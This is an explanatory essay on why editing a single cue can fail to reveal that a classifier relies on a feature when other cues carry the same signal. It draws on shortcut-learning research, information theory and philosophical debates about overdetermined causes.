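# How redundant cues hide a model's reliance on a feature

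## Inferring what a model relies on from an edit to one cue

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. It learns its rule in training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples. Any rule that produces those matches will do, so finding out which one the model learned requires experiments. A common experiment is to change one thing in an input and see whether the answer changes.

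The experimenter usually wants to learn about a *feature*, a property of the input that the model may use, such as the habitat in which a bird appears. What the experimenter can actually get hold of is a *cue*: a concrete part of the input that carries information about a feature or about the label, such as the strip of water behind this particular bird. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) takes as its running example a classifier that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a model can score well by sorting the backgrounds and ignoring the birds. The survey calls this a shortcut, because the background is irrelevant to the task as its designers meant it. (Had they wanted to classify habitats, the background would have been the relevant part and the bird the shortcut.)

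An ordinary test set will not expose the shortcut, since water and waterbirds go together there too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always in the other two corners. The network could therefore sort the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. All three rules also work on any test picture from the same source. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

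A model's accuracy can be much lower when cues conflict than when they agree. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, drew handwritten digits with a texture assigned to each digit and trained simple classifiers on ten fixed representations of the images. When the texture matched the digit in every training example, the classifiers got 98.7 percent of test images right if texture and digit agreed, but only 0.5 percent if they disagreed. When they disagreed, 97.5 percent of the classifiers' answers were the digit assigned to the texture. When the texture matched the digit only at the rate of chance in training, accuracy was 61.7 percent on images where the two agreed and 58.9 percent on images where they disagreed. Testing only on images where they agreed would have made the first kind of training look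 better and hidden its failure under conflict.

### Contrast sets and cue-conflict images

One way to separate redundant cues is to make a small edit that changes the right answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that the makers of a dataset do this by hand for a sample of their test inputs. The edited versions of one original input form a *contrast set*. In one example, the original pairs two photographs with the true sentence that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face in one of them. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the sentence false, so a model that does the task must change its answer too. The researchers built contrast sets for ten language datasets, and strong models of the time did worse on the edited inputs in all ten. Scores fell from 93.8 to 84.2 percent on film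 reviews and from 79.9 to 54.2 points on a reading test that involves arithmetic. The edits are small but can change more than one cue. For example, turning one negative film review into a positive one took changes in five places.

*Cue-conflict images* contain both cues, each indicating a different answer. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one image in the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of a second. The best known is a cat with elephant skin. They showed the pictures to people and to four convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the period, trained on ImageNet photographs. Among the answers that named either the shape or the texture, people gave the shape 95.9 percent of the time, while the network ResNet-50 gave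 the texture 77.9 percent of the time. The researchers had first tried removing texture by using silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did badly on these, but the failure was hard to interpret because such pictures look so unlike photographs.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes cue conflict as still the standard test of this kind, but argues that it needs repair. One of its criticisms is that the score is a ratio, so a model that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80 percent and 20 percent. A conflict shows which cue the model follows when the two disagree. A cue that loses every conflict can still contribute a good deal to the model's predictions when the other cue is missing.

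### The argument from an unchanged output

Suppose now that a tester makes a *single-cue edit*, a change to one cue with the rest of the input left as it was, and gets a *null result*: the output shows no change, or none above the threshold that the tester has set. The tempting conclusion is that the model does not rely on that cue. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The edit changed cue A and nothing else.
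2. The output did not change.
3. If the model relied on A, changing A alone would change the output.

Therefore the model does not rely on A.

The argument is valid, so rejecting its conclusion means rejecting a premise. The first two premises can fail for practical reasons, because the edit may alter other cues or the threshold may be too high to detect a small change. The third has a more fundamental problem, which is that a second cue carrying the same signal can keep the output from changing after A is removed. Similarly, if two rocks hit a window at the same moment, the window would still have broken without the first. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) makes this point about research that switches off parts of a neural network one at a time. When any one of several parts is enough by itself, switching off just one changes little, and the researcher may miss them all.

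People do argue from null or near-null results. Gardner and colleagues tested a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, on pairs such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". The "with" phrase belongs to "talks" in the first sentence and to "demanded" in the second. The parser got both versions right in only 17.3 percent of pairs. Gardner and colleagues concluded that it almost never adjusts to the content of the phrase and relies instead on how strongly the verb and the noun each attract the word "with". That may well be right, but the same figure would fit a parser that does use the content of the phrase when the verb and noun don't settle where it belongs, if they did settle it in most of the test sentences.

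A similar problem arises in the dispute over texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one kind of cue at a time and measured how much accuracy survived. ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy after a filter smoothed the texture, but only 28 percent after the researchers cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which wrecks local shape. They inferred that such networks do not rely strongly on texture. This inference needs premise 3, because a cat's outline and fur point to the same answer in a natural photograph, so shape may have covered for the missing fur. The 28 percent result suggests that texture alone could not cover for missing shape, but shape could still have covered for missing texture. Burgert and colleagues also object that the elephant-skinned cat's texture fills the background as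 well as the animal, which gives texture more than its fair share of the image. This objection does not depend on premise 3.

The opposite inference, from a changed output to reliance, is much safer. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, predicted the outcomes of claims before the UK Employment Tribunal from summaries of the tribunal's own decisions, in which a phrase like "respondents failed to" can give the result away. They picked out 200 such phrases among the 5,000 that their classifier took as input and deleted them all from the test texts, on the reasoning that a substantial drop in the score would show that the classifier had learned to depend on them. So it would. A small drop would have been much harder to read, because this corpus has signal to spare. A classifier that saw only the 200 phrases outperformed human experts,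 and a classifier retrained without them lost a negligible amount. (The retrained classifier is a different model, of course. Its score shows what the remaining text has to offer and says nothing about what the first classifier used.)

### A classifier with two cues

A toy model makes the failure of premise 3 exact. Let an input contain two cues, A and B. Each takes the value +1 if it supports a certain answer, 0 if it is absent, and −1 if it supports the alternative. The model combines them into *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of the answer divided by the probability of the alternative. Many classifiers add up evidence on this scale. The logistic function turns log-odds $L$ back into a probability:

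$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L}}$$

Log-odds of 0 give a probability of 0.5, and log-odds of 3 give 0.953, or about twenty to one.

The table gives the probability of the answer under two rules. Under the first, the model does not use A, and $L = 3B$. Under the second, either cue is enough. $L$ is 3 times $A + B$, with the sum cut off at −1 and +1, so a second cue on the same side adds nothing.

| Input | Model that ignores A | Model for which either cue is enough |
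|---|---|---|
| A and B both present (+1, +1) | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| A removed (0, +1) | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| B removed (+1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.953 |
| Both removed (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A reversed (−1, +1) | 0.953 | 0.5 |

If a tester removes A from an input that contains both cues, the result is 0.953 before and after the edit with either model. Because the results are identical, more precise measurement won't distinguish the models, and neither will testing a thousand more inputs if they all contain B. Removing B does distinguish them, since one model then gives 0.5 and the other 0.953. But a tester who suspects A and has never thought of B has no reason to remove B.

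Reversing A also distinguishes them, and it leaves B unchanged. This is the advantage of conflict tests, but they don't always work. The cue must have an opposite, so the test can swap a man's name for a woman's but can't reverse a photographer's signature in the corner of a picture, which is either there or not. Whether the test works also depends on the rule the model follows. If the model's output followed A only when B was absent, reversing A with B present would leave the probability at 0.953.

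*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a tiny network that behaves like the second rule. Its output rises with the sum of two inputs and then levels off. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to a very small change in an input, is also zero, so this popular alternative to removing cues also misses the network's reliance on the inputs.

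The null result depends on the output levelling off. Mueller cautions that the effects of several causes in a neural network often simply add, in which case removing any one of them changes the output. Without the cut-off in the second rule, removing A lowers the log-odds from 6 to 3, an obvious change on that scale. But the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.953, so a tester with a threshold of five percentage points would still record a null result.

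### Two senses of "relies on"

Whether the second model relies on A depends on which of two senses of "rely on" a tester is using. A model shows *single-edit dependence* on a cue if editing that cue alone changes the output. It shows *contingent dependence* if editing the cue changes the output under at least one setting of the other cues. When both cues are present, the either-cue model has no single-edit dependence on A under removal. It does have contingent dependence on A, because removing A when B is absent lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.5. The model that ignores A has neither kind of dependence on it, whatever the value of B.

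Single-edit dependence implies contingent dependence, because the input's actual setting is one of the possible settings, but the reverse does not hold. Philosophers know single-edit dependence from David Lewis's account of causation, in which an effect depends on a cause if it occurs with the cause and would not have occurred without it. As Mueller notes, Lewis took such dependence to be sufficient but not necessary for causation.

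The argument from a null result depends on the ambiguity of "relies on". If the phrase means single-edit dependence, premise 3 is true by definition, but the conclusion only repeats that this edit to this input changed nothing. If it means contingent dependence, the conclusion would be informative, but premise 3 is false whenever another cue can substitute for A.

Contingent dependence is a weak condition, because one setting of the other cues is enough to establish it, and that setting might never occur in practice. But it often does. Suppose a model that scores job applications gives the same score after a tester deletes the applicant's name, because a pronoun further down still indicates the applicant's gender. The name made no difference to that score, but it may determine the score of the next application, which contains no pronouns. If the tester wanted to know whether the model uses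 gender, the null result doesn't rule that out, because even a model that ignores names entirely could be using gender through the pronoun.

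## How cues come to be redundant, in the data and in the model

The pronoun could stand in for the applicant's name because both carried the same signal. Calling such cues redundant can mean three things: both predict the same label in the data, the trained model uses both, or either one is enough for the model's output on a given input. When a tester removes one cue and gets a misleading null result, it is usually because either cue was enough on that input. Two cues can be redundant in the first two senses without being redundant in the third.

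*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which the data contain two cues and the model uses only one. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. In one class the digit was always a zero and the vehicle a car, and in the other the digit was a one and the vehicle a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks learned to sort the pictures perfectly. When the researchers replaced the vehicles at random, the networks' outputs stayed essentially the same. When they replaced the digits at random, the outputs were no longer related to the class. The null result for the vehicle was therefore correct, since the networks had learned only the digit.

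A model can also need both cues to give the answer. Take the cues A and B from before, and let the log-odds be $L = 4(A + B) - 6$. With both cues present, $L$ is 2 and the probability of the answer is 0.881. Removing either cue lowers $L$ to −2 and the probability to 0.119, so removing one cue is enough to reveal that the model relies on it. If A and B always agree in training, this model and the either-cue model both classify every training example correctly, so a tester can't determine from the training data which one was learned.

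### Several cues of one feature, and cues of different features

The name and the pronoun in the job application are cues to the same feature, gender, and membership of a women's football club would be a third. Deleting the name leaves the other cues to gender in place, so a null result may completely hide the model's use of gender. Deleting the gender words from a biography has the same problem if the remaining text still reveals the person's gender.

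Cues of different features can also predict the same label. In UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures, both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car. Replacing the background does remove that feature from the picture, but a null result may hide the fact that the background would decide the answer in a picture without the object.

The two structures require different searches for redundant cues. Someone who suspects that a model relies on gender can list the ways a text expresses gender and edit them all. No such list exists for an image's background, because nothing about a city street would lead them to the object beside the car. Edits that make cues conflict also have different effects. An application that pairs a woman's name with "he" is odd, and the model's response to it may be hard to interpret, whereas a city car on a country road is merely unusual.

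*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* traces such overlaps to two origins. Some come from the world. The characteristics that make a bird a waterbird also lead it to live near water, so bird and background go together wherever the pictures are taken. Others come from how people collected the data, for instance if every picture of a waterbird has a photographer's signature and no picture of a landbird does. The second kind of overlap may disappear once the model is in use. A signature that substituted for the background in every test picture will then be missing, so the earlier null result will be a poor guide to what the model does.

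### Measuring redundancy in the data

Information theory gives an exact definition of redundancy in the data. The mutual information $I(Y;A)$ is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing cue A reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$. If the label has two equally common values, there is one bit to learn. The conditional information $I(Y;A \mid B)$ is the reduction that A brings to someone who already knows B. Given B, A adds no information about the label when

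$$I(Y;A \mid B) = 0$$

A cue that has nothing to do with the label also meets this condition, so redundancy requires in addition that $I(Y;A)$ is above zero.

The relation need not run both ways. Park and colleagues give a formula for a cue $T$ that matches the label with probability $p$, when there are $K$ equally common classes and the mismatches fall evenly on the other classes. It amounts to

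$$I(Y;T) = \log_2 K - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2(K-1)$$

where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the cue matches. The last term is the uncertainty that remains, when it doesn't match, about which of the other classes is right.

Suppose there are two equally common classes of bird. The bird itself always identifies the class, and the background matches the class in 90 percent of pictures. The bird then gives 1 bit of information about the class, and the background gives 0.53 bits. The background adds nothing for someone who has already seen the bird, while the bird adds the remaining 0.47 bits for someone who has seen only the background.

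Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that two cues give about a label into four parts. The redundant part $R$ is available from either cue. Each cue may have a unique part, $U_A$ or $U_B$, which the other lacks. The synergistic part $S$ is available only to someone who knows both cues. The parts add up as follows:

$$I(Y;A,B) = R + U_A + U_B + S$$

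$$I(Y;B) = R + U_B$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $I(Y;A \mid B) = U_A + S$. A therefore adds nothing to B when it has no unique information and the combination has no synergy. Three cases with cues of one bit each show the pure forms:

| Label | $I(Y;A)$ | $I(Y;B)$ | $I(Y;A,B)$ | $I(Y;A \mid B)$ | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both copies of the label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Redundant |
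| A is a copy, B never varies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Unique to A |
| Label is 1 if A and B differ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Synergistic |

In the synergistic case, each cue is useless for prediction by itself, but a model that has learned the rule reverses its answer whenever a tester flips either one. Single-cue edits therefore detect this kind of reliance. They can fail to detect reliance when the cues are redundant.

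How much of the total information counts as redundant depends on the measure. Williams and Beer take, for each value of the label, the smaller of the amounts that the two cues provide, and average over the values. If the label consists of two independent bits, and A gives one and B the other, each cue provides one bit about every value. Their measure therefore puts the redundancy at one bit, although the cues share no information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) keeps the four parts but measures redundancy differently. The conditional information $I(Y;A \mid B)$ does not depend on the choice of measure. It is one bit in this example, which correctly implies that A is not redundant given B.

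All of these quantities describe the dataset, but some of the information in it may be much harder for a model to extract than the rest. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) therefore distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, the fraction of examples in which it matches the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract and use it. In the pictures of digits and vehicles, the two halves had equal predictivity but very different availability.

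### Duplicated cues and the size of weights

The simplest case of training with redundant cues is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that cues A and B are exact copies and that the model fits the data best when their weights add up to 1. Every split of that total gives the same predictions, but many training procedures also penalize large weights. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ for an even split and $1^2 + 0^2 = 1$ when all the weight is on one cue, so training spreads the weight across both. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, it is 1 for both of these solutions and every split in between, so it does not determine which one training reaches.

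How the model divides weight among the copies determines how much its output changes when one copy is removed. Suppose the copies together contribute log-odds of 3, which gives a probability of 0.953. With two equally weighted copies, removing one leaves log-odds of 1.5 and a probability of 0.818. With ten, removing one leaves 2.7 and a probability of 0.937. A tester with a threshold of five percentage points would then record a null result for each of the ten cues, even though the model uses all of them.

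Real cues are rarely exact copies of each other. If A is twice as strong as B, meaning its values are twice as large, the fit now requires $2w_A + w_B = 1$. The table shows which weights minimise each penalty and how much of the output then comes from each cue.

| Penalty | $w_A$ | $w_B$ | Share from A | Share from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 0.4 | 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| Sum of absolute weights | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
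| Largest absolute weight | 0.333 | 0.333 | 67% | 33% |

The penalty on absolute weights is now smallest when the whole output comes from the stronger cue. The last row matters because training can act like a penalty even when nobody adds one. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two earlier results for linear models that can separate the classes completely. Gradient descent, which changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, tends towards the solution that keeps the largest weight as small as possible. Both methods therefore use both cues here, and Adam does so more evenly.

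### When a network learns only the simplest cue

Networks trained on the pictures of digits and vehicles did not use both halves, although the reasoning for linear models predicts that they would. Networks also ignored predictive cues in other data. Shah and colleagues measured a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to sort the examples by that cue alone. The simplest cue needs a single cut-off, while a cue whose values alternate between the classes in bands needs several. In one experiment the data contained one simple cue and 249 banded ones, all perfectly predictive. Randomising all 249 banded cues left the network's ranking of the examples perfect, while randomising the simple cue reduced it to chance.

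The networks could have learned the other cues. Networks trained without the simple cue learned the banded ones and reached full accuracy, and one of the image networks got 95.4 percent of vehicles right when it trained on vehicles alone. Researchers call the preference for the simple cue *simplicity bias*. It can reduce accuracy. When the simple cue was right only 95 percent of the time, networks still relied on it and ignored banded cues that were always right. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) tested for the bias on ordinary photographs, including some of waterbirds and landbirds, and found that their networks depended on only a few weighted sums of the input. That is weaker evidence about cues, because one weighted sum can combine the bird with its background.

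A network that used the vehicle only when there was no digit would also have failed the test with randomised digits, because half of those digits point to the wrong class. Vasudeva and colleagues replaced the digit half with black instead. In their training pictures, the vehicle always matched the class and the digit matched it 95 percent of the time. They scored each network on whichever combination of digit and vehicle it handled worst, so a network that gave the same answer to every picture would score zero. With the digit blacked out, networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, scored 1.7 percent. Networks trained with Adam scored 20.6 percent.

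The earlier layers of the SGD networks still contained much of the information about the vehicle, but the original last layer made almost no use of it. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, on examples in which digit and vehicle were no longer linked, the score on complete pictures rose from 0.8 to 71 percent. Finding information about a cue inside a network therefore does not establish that the output depends on that cue.

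Which cue a network relies on depends on how it is trained as well as on the data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the digit-and-vehicle experiment with a small network. At first, swapping the digits for those of the other class caused errors on nearly every picture, while swapping the vehicles changed nothing. The researchers then identified the main directions in the network's weights and trained new networks on the same pictures that could not use those directions. After several rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 70 percent of pictures.

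Changing the optimizer can affect how a network learns redundant cues. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, at a position that depended on the digit. They compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer that takes equally large steps in all the directions in which a layer's weights need to change. SGD learned the stronger cue first and then the other, while Muon learned both together. At the end of training, when the shape and the pixel indicated different digits, the SGD network's predictions matched the shape more often and the Muon network's matched the pixel more often.

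On images without the pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel had been faint in training, and a lower one when it had been bright. SGD thus favours the stronger cue, as in the linear example, and the stronger cue may not be the one a person would call simpler.

### The amount of data and the reliability of the cue

With the training method held constant, the amount of data can decide which cue a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs a fixed number of bits to write down, $C$, and then $D$ further bits per example to correct what it fails to predict. A complex rule gives the shorter total once the number of examples exceeds

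$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{complex}} - C_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}$$

If the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to write down and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch comes at 10,000 examples. If both cues predict the label perfectly, the complex rule saves nothing and no amount of data causes a switch, which fits the digits and vehicles. The formula may also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks kept relying on a cue that was right only 95 percent of the time. That cue was uninformative in a tenth of the examples, so learning the banded cues saved 0.1 bits per example, compared with 1 bit if the simple cue had been missing. A sample large enough to learn the banded cues without the simple cue could easily have been too small to make them worth adding to it.

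Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits, where the network had to tell whether a digit was below or above 5 and colour was a simpler but less reliable cue. In other runs, a watermark was the more predictive but more complex cue. Across their set-ups, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Real networks switched gradually, rather than suddenly as the theory implies, and used both cues at sizes near $N^*$. At these sizes, redundant cues in the data are most likely to lead the model to use both.

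Park and colleagues varied the reliability of the simple cue instead. Besides the textured digits, they used photographs of ten kinds of object, with a faint texture laid over each photograph. During training, the texture matched the object with probability $p$. They then tested on pictures in which the texture did not match the object, and on pictures without the texture. The figures are averages for simple classifiers trained on seven fixed representations of the images. The values in bits are calculated from their formula.

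| $p$ in training | Bits from texture | Conflict: answer follows object | Conflict: answer follows texture | Texture removed: answer follows object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% |
| 0.75 | 1.72 | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| 1.00 | 3.32 | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |

The object determines the correct label in every row, so the texture adds no information for anyone who can recognise the object. But the texture's influence on the classifiers rises steadily with its reliability, partly because the classifiers can't recognise every object from the representations. When they can't, the texture gives them extra information about the label.

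A cue's reliability in later training can undo the effect of its reliability in earlier training. Park and colleagues also trained two whole networks on the photographs. After training with a texture that was no more predictive than chance, the networks followed the object in 30.5 percent of conflicts and the texture in 6.8 percent. One further pass through data with a highly predictive texture changed these figures to 4.7 and 82.7 percent. After 48 passes, the networks followed the texture every time. A test done before this further training would have badly misrepresented what the networks relied on afterward. The textures were artificial, though, so reliance on shortcuts in natural photographs may change at a different speed.

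The bottom row of the table shows why conflict and removal tests are both needed. Classifiers trained with a perfectly reliable texture identified the object correctly 35.6 percent of the time when the texture was removed, but only 11.4 percent of the time when it conflicted with the object, about as often as guessing among ten classes would. The object therefore had some influence on these classifiers, which the texture concealed in the conflict test. Classifiers trained on degraded images with the same perfectly reliable texture were right only 12.9 percent of the time without it, so they could use little besides the texture.

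## Overdetermination: when each of several cues is enough

When a model uses two cues and either is enough to produce its answer, there is equal reason to call each one a cause of that answer, yet the answer stays the same if just one is removed. Philosophers of causation have long argued about cases with this structure. In their standard example, two vandals throw rocks at a window, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it.

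The usual terms come from *Postscripts to "Causation"* (Lewis, 1986). Two events are *redundant causes* of a third if all three occur and two conditions hold:

1. If either event had occurred without the other, the effect would still have occurred.
2. If neither had occurred, the effect would not have occurred.

The cues in the either-cue model meet both conditions.

Lewis divides redundant causation into two kinds. In *preemption*, one event causes the effect and the other would have caused it if the first had not, as when one rock breaks a window and a second flies through the empty frame. In *overdetermination*, nothing distinguishes the two events, so either both are causes or neither is.

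The simplest test of causation is whether the effect would have occurred without the suspected cause. This test fails in cases of overdetermination. If two vandals each throw a rock at a window, and either rock alone would break it, the window still breaks when one rock is removed. By this test neither rock is a cause, even though the rocks broke the window. The two rocks together do pass, since the window would have survived if neither had been thrown.

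Failing the test need not rule a suspect out, because Lewis's original theory also allowed a cause to work through a chain of events, each depending on the one before. That doesn't help here, because the breaking of the window does not depend on any stage of either rock's flight. In *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2004), he calls it obvious that the simplest analysis breaks down in cases of redundant causation. (Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation instead tests one event while holding some of the others fixed.)

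### Is each rock a cause, or only the pair?

Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, names the two possible answers. *Individualists* hold that each throw caused the window to break, while *collectivists* hold that only the two throws together did.

A philosopher's answer often follows from a general theory of causation. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred, collectivism follows. If a cause is something that guarantees the effect, given the laws of nature, individualism follows, because each rock was enough. J. L. Mackie also started from sufficient conditions, but he excluded any event missing from another sufficient set of conditions that actually occurred. Each rock is missing from a sufficient set that includes the other, so Mackie was a collectivist.

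Lewis doubted that people have firm common-sense opinions about such cases, and was content to accept whatever followed from the theory that best handled the clearer ones. Schaffer classes Lewis's 1986 position as collectivist. Lewis later proposed that a cause is something that influences when and how the effect occurs. Schaffer notes that this makes each rock a cause after all.

Schaffer is an individualist, and he starts from what people use causes to do, which is to predict, explain, control and assign blame. Anyone who knows that the left-hand rock is coming can predict that the window will break. Mentioning that rock explains the damage, even to someone who never hears of the other one. Throwing it faster would have broken the window sooner. And a judge would be unlikely to acquit the person who threw it because someone else threw a rock too.

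D. H. Mellor used much the same list to defend collectivism. He argued that a cause can be used for prediction, explanation and control only if it raises the probability of its effect. When one rock is already certain to break the window, the other cannot raise the probability. Schaffer replies that causes don't always raise probabilities. If a feeble thrower's attempt stops a strong thrower from throwing, the window's chance of breaking goes down, but the feeble thrower may still break it.

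Schaffer also distinguishes the actual chance of an event from what a person has reason to expect. Someone who knows of neither rock and then hears about one should become much more confident that the window will break. Similarly, an observer who has seen only A can predict the either-cue model's answer from it, although an observer who already knows that B is present learns nothing more about the answer from A.

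The point about control applies less well to models. A faster rock breaks the window sooner, but strengthening A has no effect once the either-cue model's output has levelled off. The output changes only if A supports the opposite answer.

Louis Loeb thought that some uses of causation favour individualism and others collectivism. Suppose someone recalls an acquaintance's name just as a friend whispers it. Loeb counts this as remembering, which requires that the person's earlier knowledge of the name caused their present knowledge, so here an overdetermining event has to count as a cause by itself. But when two assassins shoot the same victim at once, Loeb finds it unclear that either of them killed the victim, and he concludes that killing requires a collectivist notion of cause. Schaffer objects that this uncertainty doesn't show that neither assassin killed the victim. Even if neither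 did, each could still have caused the death, because Loeb's premise is only that killing requires causing, and killing may require more.

Schaffer next points out that each rock follows an unbroken path to the window and delivers its energy there. A collectivist can reply that causes normally have unbroken paths to their effects and effects normally depend on their causes, so the two signs conflict here and cancel out. Schaffer trusts the path more, because preemption already shows that an effect need not depend on its cause.

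This argument is harder to apply to the either-cue model. The model adds the two cues to get 2, and the cut-off reduces this to 1. There is no fact about whether the discarded unit came from A or from B, so it is hard to say which path reached the output. Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, argues that it is sometimes indeterminate whether one event caused another, and the cut-off may produce such a case.

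Schaffer also poses a dilemma for collectivists about how the pair of rocks breaks the window. If neither rock does anything to the window by itself, it is unclear how the two together break it. If each rock causes part of the damage, that part would have been enough to break the window, so it is hard to see why the rock isn't a cause of the breaking.

The model that needs both cues makes the collectivist position look even odder. Each of its cues passes the simple test, so collectivists who rely on that test must call A a cause in this model, where A can't produce the answer alone, and deny that it is one in a model where it can. This is consistent, because the test shows only whether a cue was needed, not whether it was enough. But a tester who wants to know what could drive a model's answers needs to know both.

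Schaffer's final argument concerns how people talk about causes. People who hear about nine riflemen tend to think that each of them caused the prisoner's death, while those who hear about one firing squad tend to think that the squad caused it. He attributes this second, collectivist reaction to the habit of singling out one cause as "the" cause and treating the others as irrelevant. People leave out the gunpowder in the same way, though it was certainly a cause.

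Mellor explains the individualist reaction by saying that people confuse being enough for an effect with causing it. Schaffer answers that people would then make the same mistake in cases of preemption. A rock that arrived after another had already broken the window was also enough to break it, but nobody calls it a cause.

### What each view implies about reliance on a cue

Suppose an input contains both cues, the model follows the either-cue rule, and a tester asks whether the answer relied on A. An individualist says it relied on A and also on B. A collectivist says it relied on A and B together, but on neither one individually. They agree about the probability the model gives for every combination of cues, so no edit to the cues could settle their disagreement.

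For a collectivist, "the answer did not rely on A" is true but misleading if a test report says only that. The answer did not rely on B either, but it did rely on the two together. A reader who learns only about A will conclude that the model ignores A, which neither view implies.

The disagreement matters less when both cues express the same feature. Suppose A is an applicant's name, B is a pronoun, and nothing else indicates the applicant's gender. Both sides can then say that the score relied on gender. But if A is the street behind a car and B is the object next to it, the two cues don't express a single feature. A collectivist would have to say that the answer relied on the street and the object together, which does little to help someone decide which one to vary in the next set of training pictures.

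Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that philosophers should look for a single causal relation and would rather describe the many ways events can be connected. A tester can follow this advice by reporting the output for each combination of cues instead of giving one verdict on A. This requires more than one edit. *Varieties of redundant causation* (2013) points out how hard it can be to identify causes in redundant cases when the underlying structure is unknown, and a tester who has removed only A does not know that structure.

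### Describing the effect more finely

In 1979 the philosopher Martin Bunzl argued that overdetermination is impossible. Two rocks that hit a window together deliver more force than one, so without one of them the window would have broken slightly differently. If "the effect" means the exact way the window broke, then both rocks were necessary, and they were joint causes, like the match and the oxygen in a fire.

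Schaffer accepts that this follows if any difference in the details makes a different event, but thinks this standard is far too strict. A hound baying in the distance during a murder presumably makes some tiny difference to how the murder happens, so by this standard the hound would be one of its causes.

Lewis had made the same objection with a firing squad. If death by eight bullets is a different event from death by seven, it is also a different event from death by nine. A gentle soldier who held his fire would then have caused the death just as much as the soldiers who shot. In another of his examples, a man eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The dinner slows the poison and slightly changes the time of death, but it does not cause the death.

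Getting rid of overdetermination without creating these spurious causes would require a strict standard for the rocks and a lenient one for the dinner. Lewis did not rule out such a double standard, but he knew of no account of how it would work. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* suggests instead that philosophers have confused two notions of cause, one that ignores what people find relevant and one that takes it into account. The dinner might then be a cause only in the first, wider sense.

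Schaffer also replies to Bunzl with an example in which two wizards cast spells at the same moment, each enough to turn a prince into a frog at midnight. Magic need not obey the laws that make two rocks hit harder than one, so the frog could be exactly the same with one spell as with two. Lewis was willing to set aside cases in which a second cause makes no difference at all, because he thought they were probably contrary to how the world works. But a computer program can easily contain such a case. The cut-off in the either-cue model produces exactly the same number whether one cue is present or both are.

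Testers face a version of Bunzl's question when they choose which output to record. A classifier computes a score, such as the log-odds, and then reports the label that the score favours. Take a model that simply adds its evidence:

$$L = 3A + 3B$$

The table compares this additive rule with the either-cue rule.

| Input | Additive rule: log-odds | Additive rule: probability | Either-cue rule: log-odds | Either-cue rule: probability |
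|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues present | 6 | 0.998 | 3 | 0.953 |
| One cue removed | 3 | 0.953 | 3 | 0.953 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

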